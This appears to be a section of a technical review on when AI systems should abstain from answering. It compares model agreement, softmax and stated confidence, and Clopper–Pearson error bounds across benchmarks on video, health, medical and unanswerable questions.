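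One confidence score for the final model's predictions was the share of nine other checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that chose the same object. The other was softmax confidence, the probability the final model assigned to its chosen object. All nine checkpoints agreed with the final model on 18.4% of the queries, and 35.3% of those answers were wrong. A softmax threshold set to answer the same share of queries had an error rate of 29.4% and needed one copy of the model instead of ten.

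Agreement was also worse calibrated than softmax. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.272, compared with 0.102 for softmax. The model was right on 37.7% of these queries, while average confidence was 64.3% by agreement and 48.0% by softmax.

The ranking reversed on the 1,759 easier queries, where the room contained only one object of the right kind. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.868 on these queries, compared with 0.843 for softmax. A developer who tested only easy queries would have chosen agreement, although softmax did better on the hard ones.

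Checkpoints from one training run are very similar predictors with the same evidence, so this result is of little use for judging agreement between an end-to-end model and a pipeline. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) used even more similar predictors, copies of one language model stored at different numerical precisions. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, disagreement between the copies was slightly worse at ranking answers than the model's own entropy. Adding disagreement to the model's confidence brought no improvement at that size and only a tiny one for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

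Agreement is a better confidence measure when the models are really different. *FORUM* (2026) had models locate the object in an image that matches a given phrase. With three models, an answer was right 31% of the time if no other model shared it, 60% if two models agreed and 85% if all three did. When a model consistently gave the same answer across repeated samples but the other models contradicted it, that answer was right only 33.3% of the time.

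The study also compared setups with the same number of runs. Combining three models from different families gave 54.6% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for three models from one family and 50.4% for three samples from the strongest model. All three setups had the same evidence, so the gain came from using different models.

A model's confidence can also be a very weak alternative to agreement. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 55.1% of the 30% it was most confident about. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on its most confident 30%. If DeepSeek-R1's confidence were as misleading on the medical exam, agreement with o1 pro would be a much better measure, but a builder would have to test both to find out.

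### Confidence when evidence is missing or misleading

For video, an agreement rule would have to beat the results already achieved with a confidence threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 five-option questions from NExT-QA, a set about everyday videos, with up to 18 frames per video. The model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. Releasing every valid answer gave a 23.6% error rate. A threshold of 0.71 reduced the error rate to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. At a threshold of 0.92, one of the 52 released answers was wrong.

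The study then cut the evidence to six frames per video. At the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% and the error rate was 9.3%. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the average probability of its preferred option rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. The paper concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

The threshold worked better than this conclusion suggests. The error rate among released answers did not rise, and the overall error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so six frames were evidently enough for most questions. Cutting the number of frames by two thirds therefore did not justify an equal drop in confidence. The 0.71 threshold would also have withheld the paper's main example of overconfidence, a wrong answer that the model gave with a confidence of 0.70.

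A harder test, in which the model received frames from only the first half of each video, supports the paper's point more strongly. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the model's preferred option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. These figures come from a separate prompt that asked for a single letter.

Missing frames leave a model with too little information, while a misleading document pushes it towards a particular wrong answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes/no health questions. With only a misleading document, they were right 42.5% of the time on average, and their confidence was no guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.477). The paper therefore combined confidence with a detector of conflict-related errors:

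score = (1 − α) · c − α · r

Here c is the model's confidence, r is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and α is 0.5. A simple classifier estimates r from the model's uncertainty measures and numerical representations of the question and documents. The table gives average results when the only document provided is misleading.

| Target coverage | Combined score: accuracy (actual coverage) | Confidence alone: accuracy (actual coverage) |
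|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47.2% (75.8%) | 40.1% (76.2%) |
| 50% | 60.8% (47.8%) | 40.4% (54.1%) |
| 25% | 72.6% (22.1%) | 39.2% (38.5%) |

The 33-point gain at the lowest target overstates the combined score's advantage, because many confidence scores were tied and confidence alone answered far more questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, where actual coverage was nearly equal (23.9% and 25.0%), the combined score was still more accurate, at 63.6% compared with 30.4% for confidence alone. When the models also received a correct document, placed after the misleading one, the average gains at the three targets were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points.

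The detector had an advantage an operator would not have, because the paper trained a separate one for each arrangement of documents, using questions with known answers. Another version was trained without those answers to predict whether confidence had fallen sharply from its level with only the correct document. With misleading documents, its AUROC was 0.460, no better than confidence. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether the retrieved documents are misleading. Disagreement with another predictor could provide some of that information, but the paper did not include a second predictor.

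### Bounding the error rate

The 13 errors among 257 matches on the medical exam give an observed selective risk of 5.1%. The true rate on similar questions could be higher, because 257 answers are a small sample. A Clopper–Pearson interval shows how much higher. Its upper limit is the error rate R at which 13 or fewer errors in 257 answers would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Here R is 7.9%, so an operator can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 7.9%. (The two-sided 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 8.5%.)

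Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, write the upper limit for e errors in n released answers as

bound = BetaInv(1 − γ; e + 1, n − e)

BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution, available in most statistics software, and γ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, here 0.05. In the proof, each question ends in an abstention, a right answer or a wrong answer. Given the number of released answers, each is wrong with the same probability R, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, for which the interval is exact. The argument holds however the system decides when to answer, even if the signal is poor.

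The exam results support certifying an error limit of 8% but not 5%. To certify 5%, the two models could have shared no more than six errors in the 257 matches. With ten times as many matches and the same observed error rate, the upper bound on the error rate would fall from 7.9% to 5.8%. To certify 1%, an operator would need 299 matches with no errors.

A builder who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one needs a stricter calculation, because one may look safe by luck. Dong and Shinnou fix a list of K thresholds in advance and divide γ by K, which keeps the chance that any of the K bounds is wrong below γ. With ten thresholds, 13 errors in 257 answers would give a bound of 9.7% instead of 7.9%. Their theorem requires this correction, but their pseudocode leaves it out. A plain agreement rule has only one setting and needs no correction, unless the builder used the labelled questions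 to choose between ways of comparing answers.

In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied this kind of bound to a disagreement score. They wanted to detect misquoted Qur'anic verses and Hadiths (sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad) in language model output. They combined seven runs from different model families and abstained when too many runs disagreed with the majority. To choose the threshold, they took a calibration sample from a 60/40 split of the labelled data and used a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of thresholds tried. The system reached 94% accuracy while abstaining on 44% of the passages.

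All these bounds assume that the labelled questions and the future ones come from the same distribution, and that the system does not change. A new language model, search index, comparison method or kind of question therefore requires a new labelled sample.

An upper bound on the error rate can fail badly on new questions, as the medical samples of Wang and colleagues show. On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong, which gives a 95% upper bound of 15.6%. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the same model was unanimous on 29% of the questions and wrong on 79.0% of those. The MedQA calculation was correct, but MedQA results are almost no guide to the error rate on much harder questions.

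Mixing easy and hard questions in one calibration sample doesn't solve the problem, because the bound then holds for that mixture and the error rate changes if users ask more of the hard ones. Zakrzewski and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fitted one formula to convert agreement into a probability for both kinds of spatial query. The calibration error on the easy queries rose from 0.041 to 0.222. With separate formulas, the error was 0.030 on the easy queries and 0.023 on the hard ones.

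Separate bounds for each kind of question are therefore safer, but each needs its own labelled sample. In the loan example, an operator might check 300 matches on annual reports and another 300 on loan contracts. The operator would need new samples if the mix of questions within either group changed.

### Questions with no correct answer

If the analyst asks when the company repaid a loan it never took out, any date the two systems agree on is wrong. The pipeline may find no mention of the loan in the report and decline to answer, in which case the agreement rule abstains. But pipelines don't always decline when they should, as Nesterenko and colleagues found with their speech cascade.

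Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows why a single confidence score does not handle unanswerable questions well. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, half of which have no definite answer. Wagner trained simple classifiers on the probabilities each model gave to its own output and on its internal states just before it answered. Each classifier predicted either whether the answer was right or whether the question was answerable.

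| Source | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal states | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in most models, but they barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The near-perfect scores for internal states are partly an artefact of the data. A classifier that used only the words of the question, with no language model, predicted whether the question was answerable with an AUROC of 0.87.

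A second test used questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The answerable and unanswerable questions were much more alike than in the first test, and the words alone gave only 0.59. Output probabilities were close to chance, at 0.50–0.58. Asking the models directly whether the assumption was sound gave 0.43–0.67, and the classifiers trained on internal states reached 0.69–0.73. Two predictors could easily accept the same false assumption, and the confidence of either would be little help in detecting the error.

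Telling a model to look for false assumptions doesn't solve the problem. Given that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of the questions with a false assumption but also to 57% of the sound ones. When the internal-state classifier decided which questions came with the instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. False alarms fell much more than valid objections, but the model still didn't challenge most false assumptions.

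Wagner proposes setting separate limits for the two kinds of failure. The system answers only if both an answerability score and a confidence score reach their thresholds. Clopper–Pearson bounds then limit the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, here to 15%, and the share of wrong answers to answerable questions that it releases, here to 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method met both limits while releasing 75% of the model's right answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The test set contained only 16 right answers, so the two methods released 12 and 5 of them. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data and could certify both limits in 68.

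The 50% limit is very loose, but Wagner could not certify a stricter one with only about 20 wrong answers in each certification sample. An agreement rule would face the same constraint, and its operator would have to collect unanswerable questions as well as ordinary ones. If the two predictors were tested on 20 unanswerable questions and never gave matching answers, the 95% upper bound on their rate of matching answers would still be 14%.
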